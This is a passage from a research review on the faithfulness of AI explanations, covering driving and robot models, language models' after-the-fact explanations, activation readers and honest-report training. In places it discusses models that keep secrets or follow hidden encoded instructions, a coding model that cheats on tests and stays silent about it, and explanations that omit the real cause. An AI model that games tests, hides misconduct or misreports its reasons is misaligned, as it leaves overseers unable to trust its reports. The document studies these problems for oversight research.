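Their attention measurements are less convincing. When the model wrote the plan, its last layer gave 27% of its attention to the text about the car and 19% to the reasoning. Song and colleagues describe the reasoning as almost entirely disconnected, but 19% is a substantial share, and in the middle layers the reasoning received more attention than the text about the car (21% against 18%). Attention is also a poor guide to influence, as DeYoung and colleagues' results on medical reports showed.

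### Rewriting a fixed model's reasoning

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four released driving models without any retraining. They used 799 scenes from one driving dataset, DriveLM, and 349 events from another, PhysicalAI-AV. For each scene, they let the model write its reasoning, altered the text, and had the model compute a new trajectory from the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

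- **Deletion** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Rewriting** has a language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" around a stopped truck to "nudge right".
- **Negation** uses a template to deny the decision, such as by stating that there is no need to stop.
- **Borrowing** inserts a decision from another scene.

They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from each effect to remove sensitivity to wording alone. The table gives each result as a percentage of how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. They measured movement as the average distance between matching points on the two trajectories.

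| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Rewriting | Negation | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION are affected more by whether normal text is present than by what it means. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. In contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning hardly matters, but changing its meaning does. A test that only deleted the text would have classed Alpamayo-1.5 as the model whose reasoning has no effect.

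Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, since no change of meaning had more than about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because blanking the cameras puts a driving model far outside its training. In absolute terms, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is about the width of a car and could easily matter on a real road.

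It is not always a fault if the text has little effect on what the planner does. If the text recommends steering into a truck that the cameras can see, passengers would want the planner to ignore it. But a planner that can ignore its text can also act for reasons that the text omits, and a person reading the text can't tell when this is happening.

### Text that moves the car but misdescribes the movement

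Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasoning described the unedited path. For each scene where the text specified left or right, they recorded which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and data | Scenes where the path matched the text | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
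| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The model that responds most to the meaning of its reasoning is the worst at stating its own direction, with accuracy no better than chance. AutoVLA nearly always states its direction correctly, although it barely responds to changes in the meaning of its reasoning.

These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction and the car's recent motion, and either could determine both the turn it states and the turn it makes. Its text and path could therefore agree even if the text doesn't affect the path.

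For Alpamayo-1.5, the editing test measures how far the path moves, not whether it moves in the stated direction. Suppose a planner's path depends on the speed given in its text but not on the side. Changing "slow down and nudge left" to "speed up and nudge right" might move the end of the path ten metres further along the road. The test would show a large effect even though the words "left" and "right" carry no information about where the car goes.

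Part of the mismatch may also come from the scoring. A car that nudges left around an obstacle on a road that bends to the right can end up to the right of where it started. This problem affects small nudges more than full turns, and the 7-metre gap suggests that many of AutoVLA's scenes were turns. A fairer test would measure sideways movement relative to the lane.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the text Alpamayo-1.5 writes does affect the car's speed. In one scene, the model's reasoning cited a green light for traffic going straight, although the car's left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the car slowed down, and the error in its predicted path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

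They then automated the correction with a second model, trained to predict whether a half-written passage will turn out correct. It steers Alpamayo-1.5 towards better wording without changing its weights. The share of passages that an AI judge rated correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, although the change was not statistically significant on the full set of 888 drives. Because the steering altered only the reasoning text, the fall in collisions must have come through that text.

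Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that each model's reasoning had cited, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. When they reran the models, the new reasoning did not mention the object in any of the cases they used, but the new trajectory did not always follow the new plan. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its trajectory stayed about the same. An auditor who read only the text would have thought the model was responding sensibly to its surroundings.

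### Robot arms

Robot arms offer clearer cases in which changing the reasoning changes the behaviour. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example from the work that introduced written reasoning for these models. Rewriting the reasoning once per attempt, using a person's feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

Their own experiment used DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks that all start from the same scene, so only language distinguishes one task from another. They replaced the object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row covers 600 attempts.

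| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The model's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last row, the reasoning is the only input that still names the original goal, so the rise from 11.5% to 59.3% is good evidence that the arm's actions depend on the content of the text. The dependence is partial, because success was still 38 points below the normal rate. Before running the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring it to within 5 to 15 points. They checked at only one point in one task that inserting text by hand leaves the action about the same, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction.

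The effect also depends on the task. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a fixed type of goal makes more of the task clear, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. The scene seems to matter within a task too. Trinh and colleagues examined five attempts to turn on the stove with altered reasoning. The arm succeeded in the three where the substituted object was absent, and in the other two it reached for the cream cheese named in the text.

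Karnik and colleagues tested the same model and found that correcting its reasoning barely changed task success. Their steering method raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether it was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. In a smaller test of 100 attempts per condition, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences are within the margin of error.

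The edits changed the gripper's commands in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, but not reliably in the direction the text called for. When the reasoning included an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise stayed still. Staying still does not always contradict the text, because the model may write that it intends to grasp while the arm is still approaching the object, but moving the opposite way is harder to explain.

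The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the arm could still get its goal from it, and in many of their tasks the scene also narrowed down the goal. Trinh and colleagues found large effects where the reasoning text supplied information that the other inputs lacked or contradicted. Together, the results suggest that DeepThinkVLA uses its reasoning mainly to identify which object to act on, and much less to decide what the gripper does next.

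Other robot-arm models may rely more on the reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues cite a study that gave models reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. One of them, GraspVLA, completed the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests how much a robot arm model's actions depend on its written reasoning. It stops the model after each reasoning step, forces it to act, and measures how far the action differs from the one it chooses after reasoning in full. The difference was notably small when the model had written no reasoning. The paper suggests this is because the model was developed from an earlier one that acted without reasoning. If so, the model kept most of its ability to act directly after it learned to write reasoning.

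### Does training on outcomes create the link?

Yin and colleagues argue that imitation cannot teach a model to use its reasoning, because a model that copies example texts and actions can learn each separately. They add a second training stage in which the robot arm attempts tasks in simulation and receives a reward for success. The reward applies to the reasoning and the actions together, so reasoning that leads to success becomes more likely.

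Their main evidence comes from a test that limits how the arm's joints can move, so familiar tasks require new movements. In the rows marked "hidden", placeholders replace the reasoning.

| Model | Normal success | With limited joints | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model without reasoning | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only, reasoning hidden | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
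| DeepThinkVLA, after outcome training | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after outcome training, reasoning hidden | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

Yin and colleagues emphasise that the imitation-only model dropped as much as the model without reasoning, that outcome training reduced the drop to 24.4 points, and that hiding the reasoning increased it to 27.7. They conclude that outcome training turned the text into a plan the model uses.

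The third row undermines that conclusion. Hiding the reasoning made the drop 3.9 points larger before outcome training and 3.3 points larger afterwards, so the model relied on its text about equally in both cases. Outcome training reduced the drop by 8.2 points with the text hidden and by 7.6 points with it visible. It made the arm more robust, but these figures don't show that it did so by strengthening the link between reasoning and action.

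Yin and colleagues also trained a version with no reasoning at any stage, which scored 93.8% on the normal tasks, compared with 97.0% for the full model. The full model still scored 96.5% with its reasoning hidden, so most of the benefit remains without the text. This suggests that the reasoning helps through its effect on training. Hsieh and colleagues found gains of this kind when small models learned to write rationales.

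The text the model is given still affects its actions. Replacing the reasoning with random text cut average success from 96.8% to 85.1%, and from 96.8% to 60.2% on the tasks where language alone sets the goal. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model follows coherent reasoning when it is present and relies on the images and instruction when it is missing. Random text could also lower success because it is unlike anything in training. Trinh and colleagues' fluent but wrong object names avoid that problem, so they are better evidence.

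The two Alpamayo models are firmer evidence that outcome training can strengthen the link. According to Manalu and colleagues, they share an architecture and differ only in that Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning (training by reward). Two of the three changes of meaning had little effect on Alpamayo-R1 (2% and 3% of the camera effect), while all three had a substantial effect on Alpamayo-1.5 (14% to 19%). This is a single pair of models, and the training did not improve the match between stated and actual direction.

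Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, also compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene in 200 examples. After reinforcement learning, sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning had also improved, but the model's paths often got better even when the reasoning was unchanged or worse. Rewarding good paths trains a model to write accurate text only if accurate text leads to better paths.

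### Rewarding and enforcing agreement

Foutter and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning directly. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. A separate critic model checks five links, including whether the description fits the images, whether the decision follows from the justification and whether the path carries out the decision. On their measure, training with this critic improved faithfulness by 4% over a method that checks only whether reasoning and action agree, and by 18% over training on path accuracy alone. When the researchers edited images to add or remove rare hazards, the model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model.

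They acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks while computing its path some other way. Ruling that out would take an editing test, which they consider impractical as a training goal, so they train on consistency instead.

Another approach is to make it harder for the model to act without using its reasoning. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that text is too coarse to control movement, since one sentence may have to cover many bursts of action. Their robot arm model reasons in lists of numbers instead, and they removed some of the connections that would let each burst of action bypass this reasoning. The model no longer gives a readable explanation, and the action network can still bypass the reasoning because it also receives the images and the instruction.

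*Do What You Say* (2025) leaves the network unchanged and adds a check when the robot runs. It defines the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. To reduce the gap, the system considers several candidate actions and selects one whose outcome fits the plan. The plan then affects the action even if it had no influence on the candidates, because a different plan could lead to a different choice. However, if the plan misidentifies an object, the system will prefer the action that best carries out the mistake.

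## Language models that explain an answer after giving it

Users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. To reply, the model runs again, once for each new token, with the question and its answer included in the input. The explanation therefore comes after the decision and cannot change it.

The runs that generate the explanation might draw on whatever produced the answer, because a language model keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens and can use them through attention when it generates later ones. But the model could also work from the text of the answer alone and write the kind of reason that usually goes with it, as a person reading the transcript would. Both processes can produce the same fluent text. Even an explanation that omits the real cause doesn't show which process produced it, since a cause can influence the text without being mentioned.

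### Planting a cause

To test whether an explanation gives the real cause of an answer, researchers need to know that cause. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) created answers with a known cause by adding a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The sentence said that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Four small language models answered each question with and without this cue. Three of them chose the expert's option about 22% of the time without the cue, and the cue raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. For the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the increase was 29.7 points.

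Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen the cued option. For three of the four models, no more than 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. For Qwen3-8B, 6.4% did, but that figure overstates how well it reported the expert's influence. It cited the expert in 3.1% of cases where it had followed the cue and 16.7% of cases where it had resisted, so it was more likely to cite the expert when the expert had not determined its answer.

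The models always had to justify the cued option, so some explanations defend a choice the model never made. Keeping the answer constant lets later experiments change only the explanation. Eftekharizadeh also cut every explanation off after 48 tokens. A search through all 8,464 explanations for missed mentions found eight, seven of which had broken off just before naming the expert. Longer explanations would probably mention the expert a little more often, but hardly often enough to close a gap this wide.

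### Three kinds of internal evidence

Despite the low rates, the model may have used the cue to produce the explanation without mentioning it. Researchers usually offer three kinds of internal evidence for this. Each can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the cue, so Eftekharizadeh paired each with a control that was as similar to the test as possible but contained no information about which option the expert had named.

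Disabling or replacing the network's components one at a time can help identify which ones carry the cue's effect on the explanation. Some components matter for writing any fluent text, so the top components are compared with random sets of components of the same type from the same layers. In an earlier trial on the answers themselves, with a different sort of cue, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as the matched random sets. For the explanations, the ratio was only 1.85 on the questions reserved for checking, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set. The effect was also too small compared with its variation from question to question.

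Another approach copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. As a control, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from a run in which the expert named a different wrong option, and the probabilities moved by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of what they represented. In a version that kept the text length constant, the difference between the original and control effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

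The most direct evidence would come from finding the cue's representation and editing it. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activations h on question i, when the cue names option c, as

h = α_i + β_c + noise

where α_i is the contribution of the question and β_c is the contribution of the named option. Subtracting the activations for the same question under two different cues, X and X′, removes α_i and leaves β_X′ − β_X plus noise. Fitting this to many questions gives a direction v that represents changing the cue from X to X′. On questions outside the fitted data, these directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation between cues, so the activations clearly record which option the expert named.

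Eftekharizadeh then made two kinds of edit at the position where the model gives its answer. Erasure removes the part of h that lies along v:

h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩v

Replacement sets that part to the value it would have under the other cue. The largest effect was 0.0028, from erasure in Llama-3.2-3B. This was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero and larger than the effect of random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations. Many studies would have reported this as a positive result without testing further.

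The stricter control was a direction fitted the same way, but with scrambled labels for which option the expert had named. Edits of about the same size along this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that a control must reproduce less than half. If the control accounts for 70%, an effect of about 0.0008 is left that could depend on the expert's choice. Scrambling also changes which pairs of options occur together in the fitted data, so this demanding control does not perfectly isolate the cue.

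| Model | Rise in cued answers | Variation captured by the direction | Largest effect of an edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 94% | None detectable | Fails |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 97% | 0.0001 | Fails, with an effect too small to matter |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 96% | 0.0028 | Fails, because the scrambled direction does most of the same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 94% | 0.0005 | Passes for replacement, but with larger edits than the controls |

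The one passing result is hard to interpret. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacement along the cue direction beat both controls in all three repetitions. However, the edits along that direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, so their size may explain the larger effect. Changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model must justify. Even with edits of equal size, the result could mean that the model encoded a disagreement rather than the particular option. An erasure effect in the same model looked positive on a trial set of questions but disappeared on the final set.

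The cue influenced the smaller Llama model's answers less than half as much as the larger model's, yet it was just as readable from the smaller model's activations. This comparison also shows that being able to read a cue from a model's activations doesn't establish how much the cue influenced its answers.

### "Not established" is not "absent"

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments did not establish that explanations use the cue. Showing that they don't would take much stronger evidence, because each edit changed one direction at one position. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so the model could reread it while writing the explanation. As with the lender's majority vote, blocking one route may have no effect while others remain, so a model that relied heavily on rereading the cue could have produced the same near-zero results. The model could also store the cue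 in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

The cue is also artificial. A bias that a model acquired in training would not come from a single sentence in the prompt, and it could be easier or harder to trace into an explanation.

### Comparing the answer's computation with the explanation's

Instead of following one planted cause, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared all the places in a network that matter for an answer with those that matter for its explanation. They replaced a few words of the input so that the correct answer changed, and then restored the original activations at one word position and one layer at a time. Each restoration shows how far that part of the network brings back the original output. Doing this for the answer gives a grid of effects C_a, and doing it for the explanation gives a grid C_e. Their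 score is the cosine similarity of the two grids:

causal faithfulness = (C_a · C_e) / (‖C_a‖ ‖C_e‖)

A score of 1 means the same places matter in the same proportions. Across three sizes of Gemma 2 and three tasks, the chat versions always scored higher than the base versions. When the task was spotting nonsensical statements, the largest model's scores were 0.51 for the chat version and 0.39 for the base version. But the base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the chat models had none, which could account for some of the difference.

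The results also depend heavily on the choice of method. A related measure uses SHAP to compare the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. On commonsense questions, the largest model's score on that measure fell from 0.40 in the base version to 0.15 in the chat version, while its score on Yeo and colleagues' measure rose from 0.34 to 0.37.

A high score would still not show what the computation was. The replaced words determine the correct answer, so anything written about the question probably depends on them. Yoshikawa and colleagues' image models had the same limitation, because the label and the map relied on the same attention heads even when the map was misleading.

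In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. A model could answer "Sweden" by first identifying Ingmar Bergman, or by using a learned association between the film and Sweden. They extracted the intermediate step from the model's explanation and checked whether a decoding method could find it in the model's activations while it was working out the answer.

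When Gemma-2-27B answered correctly, its explanation named the right intermediate step 77.8% of the time, and the step it named was detectable in its activations 68.8% of the time. Across four models, the right step was detectable in only 48% to 65% of correct answers. The decoding method may have missed the step in some of the remaining cases. In the others, the model would have taken a shortcut and then explained its answer using the standard intermediate step. That explanation would be factually correct but would not describe how the model reached its answer.

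Finding Bergman in the activations doesn't prove that the answer depended on him either. In a second experiment, on classifying texts, Bhan and colleagues erased each concept that an explanation cited and checked whether the model's confidence changed. For correctly classified news articles, it changed for 54.6% of cited concepts in the smallest Gemma model, 96.0% in the middle one and 74.0% in the largest. This is better evidence that the models used the concepts, but given Eftekharizadeh's results, the test would be worth repeating with scrambled concepts, because erasing almost anything might shift a model's confidence.

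### How an explanation without influence can inform

An explanation that comes too late to affect an answer can still help someone predict the model's next answer. Suppose a language model screens loan applications and decides by postcode, as the original loan model did. An observer learns that it refused an applicant with a low income and an unfavoured postcode. Either feature could be the reason, so the observer can only guess whether the model would also refuse an applicant with a high income and the same postcode. If the model explains that it refused the first applicant because of the postcode, the observer can predict that it would refuse the second too.

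The explanation is informative because the same weights produced both the explanation and the decision. A model that relies heavily on postcode when deciding may do so again when it searches the application for a reason, so its explanation could be right even if it was reconstructed entirely after the decision.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a related case. It tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases built from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The observers were five other language models. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the improvement that was possible.

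The benefit varied by subject, from 6.0% of the possible improvement for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. In predictions of people's income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation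 changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers think this suggests that models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts, rather than that they are hiding prejudice.

The researchers also tested whether these explanations contain self-knowledge by replacing each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of the normalised score. For the Claude 4.5 models, the scores were 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another family's. But explanations from a model with no access to the one being explained still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so observers apparently learned mostly how a competent model would think about the case.

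The researchers randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so these results don't apply only to explanations written afterwards. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested the two orders separately. Hong and Roth asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages, and had GPT-5-mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer improved exact predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 points, while reasoning written before it improved them by 18.4 to 24.0 points. Just naming the sentence that most influenced the answer, as identified by a separate attribution method, improved them by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

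That comparison is weaker evidence against later explanations than it may seem. An explanation can be accurate about one answer without helping to predict the answer to a different question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning is more likely to help because it tends to cover more of the passage. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage never mentions the office in the second question. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so much of its value came from the information it gave about the passage.

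Explanations can thus be useful on average and still leave out a decisive cause. A model would readily discuss the features in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, such as a patient's age or type of chest pain, because they are respectable reasons. But a model that has learned what good explanations look like would seldom cite an expert's unsupported opinion, which is a poor reason for an answer.

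### Training models to name what changed their answers

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, from July 2026, tries to teach models to disclose such causes. Its researchers inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In a fresh context, they showed the model the altered question with its answer and had it write an explanation. The reward was

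r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the apparent motive from helpfulness to taking credit. If the word changed the model's answer, the model would earn the reward by mentioning the secrecy, and otherwise by leaving it out. Insertions changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned them would be right only half the time.

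With random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also trained copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies learned to detect influence about as well or better (0.54 and 0.55), but their explanations still failed to mention the influential words. A model can apparently have usable information about what caused its answer without including it in its explanation.

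For hints such as a teacher's opinion, the paper reports the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both detection and disclosure. This match looks like a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

The skill transferred well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of cause. Llama3.1-8B scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words, but training on hints did not transfer to random words. Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. This is a serious limitation because auditors most want to learn about causes that nobody thought to include in training.

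The researchers recorded which insertions were influential before training and did not update those records as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old records. Guo and colleagues found a similar drift when they trained a model on explanations without keeping its answers fixed.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) puts the reporting skill in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. Its test models had planted behaviours, such as inserting French into their replies. Across seven such behaviours and one control with nothing planted, the average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for an earlier adapter method. The control matters because an adapter can learn to report a planted behaviour every time, and the earlier method often reported behaviours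 that the control model didn't have.

### Explainers that read the model's activations

A separate model can also produce the explanation by reading the first model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the method adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling it to the same length:

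h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training data consisted of about a million examples with known answers. These were questions about the instructions in a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and prompts to give the words just before or after the point where the activation came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internals. On models that followed hidden, encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had been trained using activations only from the ordinary versions of these models, so they could not have memorised the secrets.

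An oracle might do well on easier tests by recovering the input text from the activations, without reading anything the model had concluded. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles do read something beyond the prompt, but they often guess wrong, and their wrong guesses sound as confident as their right ones because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also develop blind spots for particular concepts.

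Natural language autoencoders do without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

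This objective doesn't require z to be true or readable. The two models could develop a private code, like the selector that encoded a digit in the position of one black pixel. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalised large departures from the style of those summaries. The descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in activations after the training on summaries, and 60% to 80% at the end of all training.

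Some of the descriptions led the researchers to discoveries they could confirm with other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

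The researchers also tested whether a description captured something that influenced the model's output. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a planned rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, and changed related words too, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model dropped "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

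In normal use, the description can't affect the model, but the reconstructor makes this possible for the test. The result is consistent with the model having planned its rhyme, but pushing a model towards "mouse" might work even if it had made no plan. The useful comparison would be an equally large edit built from a description of a different activation.

The descriptions also contain invented details. A description of a text about a royal dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that false claims about the input did not become rarer with training. This is unsurprising when the reward depends on reconstruction, since a wrong king from the right dynasty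 may help the reconstructor almost as much as an accurate summary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more broadly that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Even a true description does not show what the model went on to do with the information.

### Rewarding the report separately from the answer

Training a model on one overall score gives it an incentive to hide its faults. Suppose a coding model gets one point for passing a set of tests, and a judge takes the point away if the model admits that it cheated. A model that cheats then gets 1 point for staying silent and 0 for confessing. If the developer instead scores the answer and the report separately, the model keeps its point for the tests whatever it reports and gets another for an honest report, so a model that cheats gets 2 points for confessing and only 1 for staying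 silent.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 "Confessions" method, in which the model writes a confession after its main answer and is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well it did the task. The paper reports that these confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. The rate of false confessions matters too, because a model that confessed to everything would never miss anything. The method also depends on a grader that can recognise an honest report. If the grader can't detect a particular kind of cheating, it gives full marks to reports that don't mention it, and training teaches the model to keep writing them.

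*Split Personality Training* also describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models were then more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Such transfer would be valuable because developers can check factual mistakes much more easily than hidden objectives.

Both methods train the same weights that produce the answers, so learning to report honestly can change how the model answers. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter then cannot change the main answers, just as blocking the gradient protected the bird classifier in Barratt's work. Developers can train the reporter to flag misconduct as readily as they like without making the main model worse, but training it to report misconduct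 also cannot reduce the main model's misconduct.

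## What a parallel explanation can be relied on for

A parallel explanation can help an auditor find a model's faults if it accurately describes how the model decides. It does not let a doctor fix a diagnosis by correcting the stated reason, because the diagnosis does not depend on that reason.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, list five conditions that help to match explanations to uses:

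- **Nativeness:** the things the explanation cites are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how much the output will change if someone alters those things.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for that kind of alteration.
- **Interpretation:** the human-readable label fits what the cited thing encodes.
- **Coverage:** the cited things account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

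These five conditions apply to what an explanation cites, not to the explanation's text. So if the lender's head were retrained to report postcode, it could in principle meet all five and still run in parallel with the decision.

| Use | What the explanation must get right | Must the decision depend on the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Factors that drive decisions, including unexpected ones | No |
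| Predicting behaviour | How outputs vary over the cases the user will meet | No |
| Correcting a decision by editing its reason | What each part means and what changing it does | Yes |
| Overseeing a capable system | Misconduct, even where good results reward it | Not for raising an alarm, but yes for control through the explanation |
| Contesting a decision | The factors that would change this particular decision | No |

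### Finding faults and predicting behaviour

An explanation can help find a fault just by suggesting something worth testing. An auditor who reads "unfavoured postcode" can change the postcode on a refused application and rerun the model. The rerun provides the evidence, so a wrong suggestion only wastes a test. The explanation saves the auditor from searching for the right feature, which is a lot of work in a model with 200 features, where testing every pair would mean changing 19,900 combinations for each applicant.

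An explanation that omits a factor is much weaker evidence, since the models Eftekharizadeh tested hardly ever mentioned the planted opinion that had influenced them. A parallel explanation can therefore help an auditor find a fault, but explanations that reveal no fault don't show that the model has none.

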